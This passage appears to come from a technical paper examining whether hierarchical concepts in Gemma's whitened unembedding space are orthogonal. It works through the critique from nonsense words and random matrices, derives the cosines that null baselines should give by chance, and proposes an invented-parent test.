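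The held-out test is poorly suited to finding such errors because it compares a concept's members with random tokens from the whole vocabulary. If 1,000 of the 256,000 tokens are animals, a random sample of 1,000 tokens contains about four animals. Any birds among them hardly affect the average score of non-mammals on the mammal vector. A stricter test would use the tokens of sibling concepts as the non-members. The sibling cosines are roughly such a test, and the vectors fail it.

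Relation (a) can hold all the same, because it puts no condition on how birds score on the mammal vector.

Measurements on other vectors show how the two facts fit together. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 25 vision models and 19 language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They represented each concept by the average of its members' hidden-layer vectors and took parents, children and siblings from WordNet. On average, a parent and child had a cosine of about 0.72, and the child-minus-parent vector had a cosine of about 0 with the parent. The child-minus-parent vectors of two siblings had a cosine of about −0.30 with each other, so siblings lie partly in opposite directions from their parent. The siblings' own vectors still had a positive cosine, smaller than that of parent and child.

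We can estimate the cosine between siblings by giving each child's vector length 1. Since the step from parent to child is orthogonal to the parent, the parent's vector has length 0.72 and contributes 0.52 to the inner product of two siblings. Each step has length 0.69, and with a cosine of −0.30 the two steps contribute −0.14. The siblings' cosine is therefore about 0.37, though averages over many pairs don't combine exactly. For the siblings to be orthogonal, the steps would need a cosine of −1.08, which is impossible. So siblings can be well short of orthogonal even when each step is orthogonal to the parent. These numbers come from hidden layers and simple averages, so they do not apply directly to Gemma's output layer.

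The scatter of individual tokens in Gemma also shows how approximate the vectors are. In whitened coordinates, random tokens average 0 along any unit vector, but a typical token lies about 1 away from 0. This error is small only if the concept's own tokens lie much further out. In Park and colleagues' steering test, animal tokens lay on average 5.1 above plant tokens along the unit vector from plant to animal, with a standard deviation of 1.2 across pairs.

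That is enough to tell animals from plants reliably, but it is far from what exact vectors would give, since those would make every non-member score 0. If the two lists had 1,000 tokens each, exact vectors would put them 22.6 apart, and all the variation along the direction would come from whether a token is an animal, a plant or neither. With a gap of 5.1, that distinction would account for about 5% of the variation. Even the 1.2 may be too favorable, because Park and colleagues fitted these vectors to all the tokens on the lists and measured the spread on the same tokens.

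### The animal plots

Park and colleagues introduce their result with plots from a smaller example, built from the hand-checked ChatGPT-4 lists of animals and plants. Each plot projects all 256,000 tokens onto a plane that contains two chosen vectors. The tokens on the lists are coloured and the rest are grey.

The first plane contains the vectors for "animal" and "mammal". Mammal tokens lie far out along both vectors, other animals lie far out along the animal vector only, and most of the vocabulary clusters around the origin. The two vectors meet at an acute angle. The right angle that relation (a) predicts is at the tip of the animal vector, between that vector and the line from there to the tip of the mammal vector. The second plane contains "animal" and "bird minus mammal". Birds and mammals extend about equally far in the animal direction but lie on opposite sides of it, as relation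 (b) predicts. In the third plane, for relation (c), "animal minus plant" replaces "animal".

Park and colleagues also show a three-dimensional plot in which the vectors for "mammal", "bird" and "fish" form a triangle and the arrow for "animal" is perpendicular to it. In theory, each class of tokens should sit exactly at its corner, but Park acknowledged in his reply that the tokens are "slightly dispersed" in practice. If three vectors have the same length and the same cosine with one another, their average is always perpendicular to the triangle between their tips. An "animal" vector close to the average of its children would therefore produce this picture even if the model did not represent hierarchy in any special way.

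The plots illustrate the four relations but do not test them. They cover only one family of concepts, and Park and colleagues fitted the vectors to the same tokens that appear in colour. Every mammal token helped determine both the mammal vector and the animal vector, so the mammals would lie far out along both even if the words had nothing in common.

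## The critique from made-up concepts and random vectors

Golechha and colleagues ran the code behind the animal plots, with the same settings, on inputs where they expected no such pattern. They tried emotion words, lists of random words, and the original animal lists with random numbers in place of Gemma's unembedding vectors. The plots looked much the same each time, though Golechha and colleagues judged them by eye and gave no cosines. Park later calculated two cosines from the emotion lists.

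### Emotions, nonsense and random numbers

For the emotion test, ChatGPT supplied words for six emotions: joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. The joy list includes "mirth", "bliss" and "relief", and the sadness list includes "anguish" and "melancholy". All six lists together form the parent concept, emotions. The anger and disgust lists overlap a little, as both include "displeasure" and "disdain".

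*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the first of the two forum posts, plots the emotion words in a plane that contains the sadness vector and the emotions vector. The words look about as orderly as the animals did. Another plot shows only the joy and sadness words, and the joy words cluster around zero on the sadness axis. The critics had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites.

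The nonsense test uses five lists of about 100 words each, "random 1" to "random 5", also written by ChatGPT. "Random 1" begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". In the plane spanned by the "random 1" vector and the vector for all five lists, the words fall into the same arrangement as mammals and animals. The random lists also form a simplex, the generalised triangle that Park and colleagues report for sibling categories. That simplex result is the critique's other target.

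The experiment with random numbers first appeared in the second post, in December 2024. The critics replaced the unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one, whitened it, and estimated vectors for the animal lists. The random matrix contains no information about animals, yet the vectors still formed right angles and simplices. In a comment on the first post, a reader had predicted this result and said that he and Euan Ong, who became a coauthor of the later paper, were already testing it. Another reader compared the result to problems with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to an image classifier. Some of these maps had failed basic sanity checks.

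### Why the plots could hardly have looked different

A reader of the December post by Golechha and colleagues asked why anyone would expect the nonsense plot to look different from the animal plots. The words in "random 1" lie far out along both vectors because the vectors were computed partly from those words, and the same is true of the mammal tokens in the animal plots.

We can work out how far. Suppose every whitened token is an independent random vector with 2,048 entries of variance 1, and every concept vector is the average of its tokens. Each token then makes up 1/N of the average of a list of N tokens. This alone puts it about √(2,048/N) out in the direction of that average, while tokens outside the list scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Five lists of 100 random tokens would give these average positions:

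| Tokens | Along the parent vector | Along child minus parent |
|---|---|---|
| "random 1" | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| the other four lists | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| rest of the vocabulary | 0 | 0 |

This is the layout of the animal plot, with "random 1" in place of the mammals. The layout is clearer with shorter lists. The method uses only single-token words. "Yo-yo" and "prudishness" probably aren't single tokens, and the critics don't report how many words remained. If a list shrank to 40 tokens, those tokens would lie 7.2 out along the direction of their own average.

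The same reader noticed that, in the code of Park and colleagues, the vertical axis of the plot is the mammal vector minus its projection onto the animal vector. The two axes are therefore perpendicular whatever the data.

If the critics kept these axes, the choice of axes also affects the joy plot. The emotion words have to average 0 along any axis at right angles to the average of all emotion words. If the six lists are equally long and the sadness words average 5, the other five lists must average −1. Joy words a little below zero are therefore roughly what any six lists would produce. The plot still provides some information, because joy could have come out far below anger and fear, but a position near zero is very weak evidence about how the model relates joy to sadness.

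So the nonsense plot reveals little about Gemma. But it discredits the animal plots as evidence, because neither kind of plot shows whether the words on a list have anything in common.

Distance from the centre could be more informative. One reader suspected that ChatGPT's choices weren't random enough, and the examples are indeed nearly all names of concrete things. The reader instead drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These random sets still formed simplices, but they lay closer to the centre than the animals did, and the flat plot looked less crisp than the critics' version.

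The averages of random tokens should be shorter than the averages of related tokens. The average of 100 unrelated tokens has a length of about 4.5, but it would have a length of 11 if each pair of tokens had a cosine of just 0.05. Definition 5 makes this length part of the concept vector, so comparing lengths would have been more informative than comparing shapes.

### Joy and sadness

Park objected that the critics had never estimated a vector for joy. Their plot's caption described sadness as orthogonal to sadness minus joy, but the plane contained only the vectors for sadness and for all emotions. When he estimated the sadness and joy vectors from their word lists, he got a cosine of 0.22 between the two and 0.6818 between sadness and sadness minus joy, far from the zero that orthogonality requires. He also said the plot held no information about joy, which slightly overstates the point,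 since it did show where the joy words fell.

The caption also contradicts the critics' own reading of the plot. If sadness and joy were orthogonal, the inner product of sadness with sadness minus joy would be the squared length of the sadness vector, which is not 0. If the sadness and joy vectors were also equally long, the cosine between sadness and sadness minus joy would be 0.71. Park's 0.68 is close to this, and his two numbers imply that the joy vector is 0.88 times as long as the sadness vector.

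Relation (a) doesn't apply here either, because joy is a sibling of sadness, not its parent, and Theorem 8 doesn't require a concept to be orthogonal to the difference between itself and its sibling.

The cosine of 0.22 is also about ten times the size expected for two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions. So Gemma's vectors for joy and sadness are closer together than they would be by chance, presumably because both are emotions.

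Under Theorem 4, opposites should not have a negative cosine. Joy words are non-sadness words, just like "table", so they have to score 0 on an exact sadness vector. The clustering around zero that surprised the critics is close to what the theory requires, and Park's numbers depart from zero in the *positive* direction.

According to a comment by one of the critics, Park and his coauthors also argued by email that joy and sadness are causally separable, and that some contexts should make words for both more likely. "She was overcome with" is such a context, since "joy" and "grief" are both plausible next words. The claim of causal separability is weaker, because it requires words that express joy and sadness at once, but the argument from Theorem 4 does not depend on that claim.

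Golechha and colleagues still argue that if opposites are orthogonal, a single direction cannot steer a model both ways. Subtracting an exact sadness vector would indeed make sad words less likely without favouring joyful words over neutral ones. To move from sadness to joy, one would add the joy vector minus the sadness vector, which is how the 2024 paper represents a contrast. Park's cosines imply that this at least gives the right direction, since sadness has a cosine of 0.68 with sadness minus joy, and joy has a cosine of −0.56 with it. Sadness and joy therefore lie on opposite sides of the contrast, even though their vectors are mildly similar.

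### With as many dimensions as tokens

The critics also offer a theoretical explanation for their results. If a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens and its unembedding vectors are linearly independent, whitening makes all the token vectors orthogonal to each other and equal in length. Any list of tokens then has an exact concept vector.

Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, in six dimensions. They declare a, b and c to be "bleggs" and d, e and f to be "rubes". Among the bleggs, a is a "lant", b is a "nant" and c is a "blip". None of these categories means anything. If we write **a** for the whitened vector of the letter a, with length 1, the post defines

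blegg = **a** + **b** + **c**, rube = **d** + **e** + **f**, lant = **a**, nant = **b**

and states that relations (a), (b) and (c) all hold. For (a) this is a mistake. The inner product of blegg with lant is 1, and the inner product of blegg with itself is 3, so blegg·(lant − blegg) is −2. The cosine is −0.82, far from a right angle.

The vectors have the wrong length. The unit vector in the blegg direction is (**a** + **b** + **c**)/√3, and each blegg has an inner product of 1/√3 with it. Definition 5 sets the concept vector's length equal to that number, which gives

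blegg = (**a** + **b** + **c**)/3

This is the average of the tokens instead of their sum. The lant and nant vectors stay the same because each has only one token.

| Relation | Sums, as in the post | Averages, as Definition 5 requires |
|---|---|---|
| (a) blegg·(lant − blegg) | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| (b) blegg·(lant − nant) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |
| (c) (blegg − rube)·(lant − nant) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |

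The critics' point still holds after the correction. We could call a, d and e the bleggs instead and get the same zeros, so the right angles in this space are no evidence of which categories a model uses.

Park and colleagues' whitening formula also subtracts the mean of all tokens, a step the example leaves out. Subtracting the mean makes the six vectors add up to zero, so they can't all be orthogonal. After whitening, each pair has a cosine of −0.2. Relation (a) still holds exactly, because the effect of centring cancels, as it did in the derivation.

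The lists for bleggs and lants are nested, so they are not a counterexample to Theorem 8. In an appendix to the second version of their paper, Park and colleagues acknowledge that they defined hierarchy as set inclusion, but maintain that they care about natural semantic hierarchy. The example does show that we cannot infer meaning from right angles in any model with enough dimensions.

It does not reproduce the positive sibling cosines in Gemma, though, because any invented siblings, such as lant and nant, are orthogonal before centring.

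### With fewer dimensions than tokens

Gemma-2B has 125 tokens for every dimension, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors orthogonal to each other. The critics argue that it can still make most pairs nearly orthogonal, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway.

The cosine of two independent random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions is a sum of n products, one per coordinate. Each product averages 0 and has a variance of 1/n², and the products are uncorrelated, so the sum has a variance of 1/n. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√n. For n = 2,048, this is 0.022, and fewer than one pair in 100,000 would have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. Golechha and colleagues add that the number of nearly orthogonal vectors that fit into a space grows exponentially with n, which follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

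Gemma's tokens are not random vectors, so this calculation doesn't strictly apply to them. But whitening forces part of the result, which supports the critics more firmly than their own argument does. The sum of the squared inner products over all pairs of tokens depends only on the covariance matrix, and whitening sets that matrix to the identity. If k tokens in n dimensions all have the same length after whitening, the average squared cosine between two different tokens is

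(k − n) / (n(k − 1))

For Gemma's 256,000 tokens, the formula gives a typical cosine of 0.022, the same as for random vectors, whatever the model has learned. This figure is only approximate because real token vectors differ in length. When k equals n, the formula gives 0, as in the uncentred six-letter example.

An average over 33 billion pairs allows many exceptions. For a typical token, the squared cosines with all other tokens must add up to about 124. The token could have a cosine of 0.3 with 1,000 related words, which would contribute 90 to that sum, and be almost exactly orthogonal to the rest of the vocabulary. So whitening doesn't prevent "dog" from being similar to "cat", and the cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy is a similar exception at the level of concepts. The claim on the critics' ICLR poster that whitening makes "almost everything almost orthogonal" is accurate for pairs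 of tokens picked at random, but it need not hold for words in the same category.

Near-orthogonality alone also doesn't produce the right angle in relation (a), which appears because the lists are nested. If the parent and child vectors were independent random vectors of equal length, the child minus the parent would have a cosine of about −0.71 with the parent.

Suppose the tokens are independent random vectors with standard normal entries, and each concept vector is the average of its tokens. In every coordinate, the variance of the parent's average is 1 divided by the number of parent tokens. The covariance between the child's average and the parent's is the same number, because all the child's tokens are also parent tokens. The difference between the two averages is therefore uncorrelated with the parent's average, and for normal variables this makes them independent. The cosine in relation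 (a) then has the same distribution as the cosine between two unrelated random vectors, regardless of how many tokens each concept has. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 0.022, so about 95% of the values lie within 0.043 of 0.

This explains the experiment with the untrained matrix, and it makes the critics' estimate precise once the vectors have the right length. Summed vectors would still give a large negative value for (a) in any number of dimensions. Park and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their appendix, where they show that averages of nested lists of random vectors give an inner product of about 0.

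Golechha and colleagues infer that only cosines clearly smaller than 1/√n would show more than the default behavior. The published plots are too coarse to show whether the cosines are that small, but this standard is probably too strict, because real words are related to one another and relation (a) can fail for related words. If mammals made up a fifth of the animal tokens and scored 40% above the animal average on the animal vector, the cosine would be about 0.20 by the approximation used in the derivation. A measured cosine of 0.04 rules out that case, even though random vectors would often give 0.04 too.

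### The later posts and the new baselines

Golechha and colleagues also question the scope of the theory in their December post. The 2023 paper defines concepts through pairs of single-token words, and it is unclear how to do this for concepts such as sycophancy or truthfulness. A pair can also differ in more than one way. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also as playing cards. The 2024 paper no longer needs such pairs for a concept like "animal", but it still needs a list of tokens, and no obvious list exists for sycophancy.

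By then the critics knew about the second version of the 2024 paper, whose shuffled baseline tests nearly the same thing as the critics' random matrix. One of the critics acknowledged in a comment that the new shuffling controls were much better.

The December post doesn't discuss them. It refers to the simplex plot by a figure number that no longer matches the second version, and it presents the random matrix as new evidence. One change does look like a response to Park. The first post asked why joy was so uncorrelated with sadness, while the December post asks about the individual joy *tokens*, which is closer to what the plot contains. It still gives no cosine and doesn't mention the two Park had calculated.

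In their ICLR poster in April 2025, Golechha and colleagues again stated that "similar results can be obtained from random data". The poster did not mention the split estimation in the second version, where the right angles disappeared for shuffled vectors but not for Gemma's own.

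## Which null baselines can decide the question

In the second version of the hierarchy paper, Park and colleagues test relation (a), in which the parent is orthogonal to the child minus the parent, against three baselines. The first replaces the parent with a random concept. The second shuffles the vectors among the tokens. The third combines shuffling with split estimation, in which every concept gets its own random 70% of tokens. Each baseline removes some property of the data and repeats the measurement. If the right angle remains, it doesn't depend on that property.

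The baselines are hard to interpret because "mammal" and "animal" are connected in several ways. The list of animals includes every word on the list of mammals. The words for mammals have something in common, and so do the words for animals. The other animals are also related to the mammals, which makes "animal" a natural parent for them, unlike an arbitrary list that happens to contain every mammal. Only this relatedness is about hierarchy in the ordinary sense. To test whether the right angles in Gemma reflect it, a baseline has to remove the relatedness and keep everything else.

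We also need to know what cosine to expect by chance in each case, which the paper mostly doesn't report. The calculations below are not in any of the papers, except for one derivation from this paper's appendix. They treat a concept vector as the average of its tokens' vectors. Park and colleagues used a variant of LDA, but they describe its vectors as similar to averages.

### A random concept as the parent

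For the random-parent baseline, Park and colleagues treat a random WordNet concept, such as furniture, as the parent of mammal. They compute the cosine between the furniture vector and mammal minus furniture. Both concepts are real, but neither concept's word list contains the other's. The cosines were far from 0, and they conclude that the right angles for true parents are not just a by-product of high-dimensional space. Nava and Wyart also found a large displacement when they assigned parents at random.

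High-dimensional space predicts this displacement, however. Suppose the mammal and furniture vectors are orthogonal, as two random vectors nearly would be, and both have length s. Then

(mammal − furniture)·furniture = 0 − s² = −s²

The difference vector has length s√2, so the cosine is −1/√2, the −0.71 already mentioned for independent random vectors. The furniture vector appears on both sides of the comparison, once with a minus sign. Subtracting a vector from one orthogonal to it always gives a difference that points partly away from the subtracted vector.

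If the lengths differ, the cosine is −|furniture| / √(|mammal|² + |furniture|²). The average of unrelated tokens gets shorter as the list grows, so the chance value depends on the sizes of the two lists. For a child with 200 tokens, a random parent with 50 tokens gives a cosine of −0.89, one with 200 gives −0.71, and one with 2,000 gives −0.30. So the random-parent cosines should vary widely, and nearly all should be clearly negative.

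Some similarity between the two concepts moves the result only slightly closer to zero. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.22, the value for sadness and joy, would still give −0.62. Relation (a) holds only if the cosine between child and parent equals the parent's length divided by the child's, and an unrelated pair would meet that condition only by chance.

The baseline rules out the extreme position that any two concept vectors in Gemma would satisfy (a). It can't rule out that the right angles come from high dimensions together with nested lists, because using a random parent removes both the nesting and the relatedness. So Lee and colleagues are right to doubt this comparison.

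A small change to the baseline would have suggested the opposite conclusion. If we keep the true parent in the subtraction and compare mammal minus animal with furniture, the cosine for unrelated vectors is about 0, the same as for the true parent. So a random concept looks different from the true parent only if we also subtract that concept from the child.

The same reasoning shows which of the four relations near-orthogonality produces by itself. Relation (b) compares a parent with the difference of two children. With furniture as the parent, the inner product is

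furniture·(bird − mammal) = furniture·bird − furniture·mammal ≈ 0 − 0

Relation (c) compares a contrast of two parents with a contrast of two children. If the parents are furniture and weather, the inner product of the two contrasts expands into four inner products, all close to 0. For independent random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the cosines in relations (b) and (c) would typically be within about 0.02 of 0. Both relations therefore hold for unrelated vectors, so the critics' point that nearly everything is nearly orthogonal applies to them.

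It doesn't apply to (a), as the −0.71 shows, or to (d), which compares successive steps down the hierarchy. With a random parent and a random grandparent of equal length, the inner product in (d) is again −s², but both differences have length s√2, so the cosine is −0.50. Park and colleagues also ran this version, and the values were again not close to 0.

### Shuffled vectors with all the tokens

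Shuffling removes whatever the words on a list had in common, but it keeps the sizes of the lists, their nesting, and the same 256,000 whitened vectors. When Park and colleagues used all the tokens, the shuffled cosines for (a) and (d) were close to 0, as were the real ones.

Their Appendix G explains why. Take a child with the tokens "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a parent that also has "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Let A be the sum of the child's three vectors and B the sum of the other three. The child's average is A/3 and the parent's is (A + B)/6, so

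child − parent = (A − B)/6

(child − parent)·parent = (A·A − B·B)/36

After whitening, a random token vector in d dimensions has a squared length of about d, and two different such vectors have an inner product close to 0. A·A and B·B are therefore both about 3d, so they cancel.

The general case works the same way. If the child has n tokens and the parent has m more, then

(child − parent)·parent = [(m/n) A·A − B·B + (m/n − 1) A·B] / (n + m)²

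With A·A ≈ nd, B·B ≈ md and A·B ≈ 0, the bracket becomes md − md = 0. So set inclusion alone is enough to produce relation (a), as in the earlier calculation with random vectors.

A cosine near 0 from complete token lists is therefore not evidence that Gemma represents a semantic hierarchy. This objection applies to half of the paper's main plot for (a).

Related words can still violate (a), and the bracket shows one way this can happen. Suppose a parent consists of 100 mammals and 100 other animals. Any two mammals have a cosine of 0.10, and any other pair of animals has a cosine of 0.03. Then A·A is about 1,090d, B·B is only 397d, and the cosine in (a) is 0.51. The relation fails badly when the child's word vectors are much more similar to each other than those in the rest of the parent are. Gemma's cosines near 0 show that such imbalances are rare, at least for the vectors that LDA produces.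 This is a modest fact about the model, concerning how similar the vectors within each list are.

### Shuffled vectors with separate samples

Park and colleagues' main evidence comes from split estimation, where the child's sample is no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines for Gemma's own vectors stayed near 0, while those for the shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2. Park and colleagues call a cosine of −0.2 "highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space" and infer that the right angles reflect semantic structure.

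On average, 70% of the tokens in the child's sample are also in the parent's, so the two samples are not independent. The calculation that puts −0.2 nine standard deviations from 0 assumes two independent random vectors, so it does not apply here. We can, however, calculate the effect of this partial nesting.

Let the parent have N tokens and the child N/r, so that r is the ratio of their sizes, and let p be the share of tokens sampled. The parent's vector is the average of pN nearly orthogonal tokens, which gives it a squared length of d/(pN). A token that went into this average has an inner product of d/(pN) with it, and any other token has about 0. Only a share p of the child's sampled tokens went into it. The averages therefore satisfy

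parent·parent = d/(pN)

child·parent = p × d/(pN) = d/N

For (a) to hold, these two numbers would have to be equal. With p = 0.7, the child's vector reaches only 70% as far along the parent's direction as it should. The squared length of the child minus the parent is

d/(pN/r) − 2d/N + d/(pN) = (r + 1 − 2p) × d/(pN)

and dividing by the lengths gives the chance value

cosine = −(1 − p) / √(r + 1 − 2p)

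| Parent's size relative to child's (r) | 50% samples | 70% samples | 90% samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.35 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| 3 | −0.29 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| 10 | −0.16 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| 50 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

The observed −0.2 is what we'd expect for parents two to three times as large as their children. The number of dimensions cancels out of the formula, so a wider model would give the same value. The baseline's distance from 0 depends instead on the concepts and on the share of tokens the experimenters chose to sample. When a child has a fiftieth of its parent's tokens, the shuffled value is so close to 0 that it would be hard to tell from the real one on a plot.

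The formula also connects the baselines. With p = 1, it gives a cosine of 0, the result for shuffled vectors with all the tokens. If the two samples shared no tokens, the cosine would be −1/√(r + 1). For lists of equal size, this is −0.71, the result for the random parent.

### What the split comparison tests

The shift to −0.2 comes from sampling noise in the parent's length. Multiplying the parent's vector by itself also multiplies every sampled token by itself, and with random tokens these self-products make up the entire squared length. The product of the parent's and child's vectors includes only some of them.

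We can remove the shift by sampling the parent twice. We subtract one estimate of the parent from the child and compare the result with the other estimate. For shuffled vectors, the child and the first estimate each have an inner product of d/N with the second estimate, so these terms cancel and the cosine goes back to about 0. The lists are no more nested than before, so the −0.2 comes from using the same noisy estimate of the parent on both sides of the comparison, not from the lack of set inclusion.

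Gemma's real vectors avoid the shift because their averages contain much more than noise. The child's average score on the parent's vector has two parts:

0.7 × (score of tokens in the parent's sample) + 0.3 × (score of held-out tokens)

If we divide by the parent's squared length and assume the child's tokens are typical of the parent's, the tokens in the sample average 1. With shuffled vectors, the held-out tokens average 0, so the whole expression equals 0.7. With real vectors, the held-out tokens average close to 1, so the expression is close to 1 and (a) nearly holds.

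Anyone who knew the scores from Park and colleagues' separate test on held-out tokens could therefore have predicted most of the difference between the two split curves without looking at any parent-child pair. For instance, if held-out tokens score 0.9 and the parent is twice as large as the child, the expected cosine is no further from 0 than about −0.075.

The split comparison still shows that concept averages replicate across samples of tokens. Two different samples of animal words from Gemma's vocabulary have nearly the same average, which wouldn't be true of arbitrary words. This answers the objection that the WordNet vectors are as meaningless as the critics' nonsense categories.

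Some of the replication could come from word forms such as "dog" and "dogs", as in the held-out test. For the earlier example of random nouns in four forms each, the cosine in (a) would be −0.13 for r = 2, nearly halfway from the shuffled value to 0. But word forms can't be the whole explanation. Nava and Wyart also drew 70% samples but used only one dictionary form per synset, and their cosines for true parents still gathered near 0, while those for shuffled vectors were displaced from 0.

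The comparison doesn't test whether the child is a natural category within the parent. For example, the child of "animal" could be the animals whose names begin with A to M. They have no common meaning beyond being animals, but their average replicates and should be close to the average of all animals. Held-out tokens would score as well as they do for mammals, so the cosine would again be within about 0.075 of 0. This wouldn't show that the model stores "animals from A to M" as a subcategory. The relation also doesn't identify the right level for the parent, because "animal" could be replaced by any list that contains the mammals and whose average replicates in the same way, such as "organism".

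The split doesn't affect relations (b) and (c). With shuffled vectors, the bird sample and the mammal sample each have an inner product of d/N with the animal vector. Both samples have lost the same share, so their difference is still orthogonal to the animal vector. The split does affect relation (d). If each level is r times as large as the next, the chance value for (d) is the value for (a) multiplied by √(r / (r + 1 − 2p)), which gives −0.27 for r = 2 and −0.20 for r = 3. Park and colleagues also observed this pattern, with shuffled cosines well below 0 and real cosines still close to 0.

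### Invented parents

One more baseline would separate the remaining explanations. It combines the word lists of real child concepts whose words belong together, such as mammals, musical instruments and currencies, into a single invented parent. Each child's list is still a subset of the parent's, and its average still replicates across samples. The only difference from a real hierarchy is that there is no reason to group these children together. If (a) holds for such parents after split estimation, it carries no information about which concepts belong under which.

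In a simple case we can predict the outcome. Suppose the parent has k children with equally many tokens, and the children's vectors are mutually orthogonal and have length s. The parent's vector is their average, (c₁ + … + c_k)/k. When we multiply it by c₁, only one term remains:

child·parent = s²/k

When we multiply it by itself, k terms remain, each divided by k²:

parent·parent = k × s²/k² = s²/k

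The two are equal, so (a) holds exactly. With three children, each child has a cosine of 0.58 with the invented parent, which could easily be mistaken for a normal similarity between parent and child.

Split estimation should hardly change this. Suppose each of the three lists has 100 tokens, and two tokens on the same list have a cosine of 0.10. With 70% samples, the expected cosine in (a) is −0.02. Shuffled vectors with the same lists would give −0.19. A researcher who compared only these two numbers would wrongly conclude that mammals, musical instruments and currencies form a semantic hierarchy.

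Making the children related doesn't affect the angle either. If every pair of children has the same cosine g, both products become s²(1 + (k − 1)g)/k, so (a) holds whether g is 0 or 0.22. But the parent's length does change, rising for three children from 0.58s when g = 0 to 0.69s when g = 0.22. The parent's length and the cosines between siblings show whether the children belong together, and relation (a) tests neither.

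Real families are less regular, so someone would have to run the test. If the invented parent consists of 80% mammals and 20% currencies, and the mammal and currency vectors are equally long, the cosine in (a) is 0.51 for mammals and −0.51 for currencies. If the currency vector is twice as long, both cosines are 0 again. A fair comparison would match every true parent with invented ones whose children have similar sizes and vector lengths. For example, one could keep mammals and replace birds, fish and the other siblings with equally large concepts from distant parts of WordNet.

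If the invented parents gave values clearly further from 0 than the true parents did, that would be the best evidence so far that the right angles reflect semantic hierarchy. However, the calculation suggests that the two groups would overlap heavily.

### The nearest tests so far

None of the main studies of the orthogonality claim reports this test. Golechha and colleagues invented parents, but they also used random words for the children and did not split the tokens. Nava and Wyart reassigned parents at random without adding each child's list to its new parent's list. They separately shuffled whole trees, which tests a different prediction, about how the hierarchy splits into branches.

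Shang and colleagues used randomly initialised models as their null. This comparison shows that the agreement between different trained models comes from training, but it keeps every child with its true parent. Testing children with an invented parent would also help to interpret their finding that the steps from a parent to two siblings have a cosine of about −0.30. If a parent's vector is the equally weighted average of its k children's vectors, the steps to the children add up to zero. If those steps are also equally long, the average cosine between them is −1/(k − 1) for any set of children, or −0.33 for four children.

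The most closely related work is on individual neurons. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked for "expert" neurons in the open Pythia models. A neuron is an expert for "dog" if its activation separates sentences about dogs from sentences about other things. They compiled ten small hierarchies by hand, each with one broad concept and four narrower ones. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, 42% of the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal". In two baselines with mismatched concepts, the figures were 0.6% and 8.3%. Across all ten hierarchies, the true groupings scored between 32% and 76%, and no baseline exceeded 15%.

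This measures the overlap of neurons, so it doesn't settle anything about angles. But it shows that a mismatched family can clearly fail a test that is sensitive to relatedness. Fedzechkina and colleagues generated separate sentences for "animal" and "dog", whereas the WordNet experiments built the broad concept out of the narrow ones. Some sentences about animals will still mention dogs, which could account for part of the overlap.

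Unembedding vectors allow a similar separation. We could estimate "animal" from birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and insects only, then measure how mammals relate to it. With six equally large groups whose vectors have equal length, the cosine in (a) would be −0.41 if the groups were unrelated and −0.26 if every two groups had a cosine of 0.22. Relation (a) fails in both cases, which shows how much it depends on the parent including the child's own tokens. But the true family now gives a different cosine from the invented one because its members are related.

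The table lists the cosines each baseline should give for the four relations and the cosines Park and colleagues observed. For the random parent, it assumes vectors of equal length. For the invented parent, it assumes equally large children with vectors of equal length. For the shuffled vectors with 70% samples, each parent is two to three times as large as its child.

| Baseline | Removes | Keeps | (a) | (b) and (c) | (d) |
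|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parent | nesting and relatedness | real concepts | −0.71; observed far from 0 | 0; not tested | −0.50; observed far from 0 |
| Shuffled, all tokens | everything the words have in common | nesting | 0; observed near 0 | 0; not tested | 0; observed near 0 |
| Shuffled, 70% samples | everything the words have in common, and part of the nesting | 70% of the child's sample in the parent's | −0.24 to −0.19; observed about −0.2 | 0; not tested | −0.27 to −0.20; observed well below 0 |
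| Invented parent, 70% samples | relatedness of the children | real children, and the same partial nesting | about 0; not tested | about 0; not tested | about 0; not tested |

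## How estimation choices shape the result

In the baseline calculations, a concept vector was the average of its tokens' whitened vectors. Park and colleagues used LDA instead in their main experiments, which can bring the cosine in relation (a) close to 0 where averages would give 0.4. The inner product and the word lists also affect the result. The calculations below are not in any of the papers unless a source is named.

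### The LDA estimator

Let m be the average of a concept's whitened tokens and C an estimate of their covariance matrix. The estimator is

u = C⁻¹m / |C⁻¹m|

v(w) = (u·m) u

Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the vector away from dimensions in which the concept's tokens differ a lot and towards dimensions in which they agree. This fits the theory, because Theorem 4 requires all tokens of a concept to have the same projection onto the vector.

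The difficulty is estimating C. A covariance matrix in 2,048 dimensions has about 2.1 million separate entries, and the smallest concepts have only 50 tokens. The ordinary sample covariance S then has no inverse, as Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, point out. Their remedy, which Park and colleagues adopt, is to mix S with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

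C = ρμI + (1 − ρ)S

Here μ is the average variance per dimension, and ρ is a weight between 0 and 1. The ideal ρ is the expected squared error of S divided by the expected squared distance between S and μI. The less reliable S is, the more weight the identity gets. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls the matrix's largest and smallest variances towards their average. If ρ is 1, C is a multiple of the identity and the LDA vector is m.

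### Data piling

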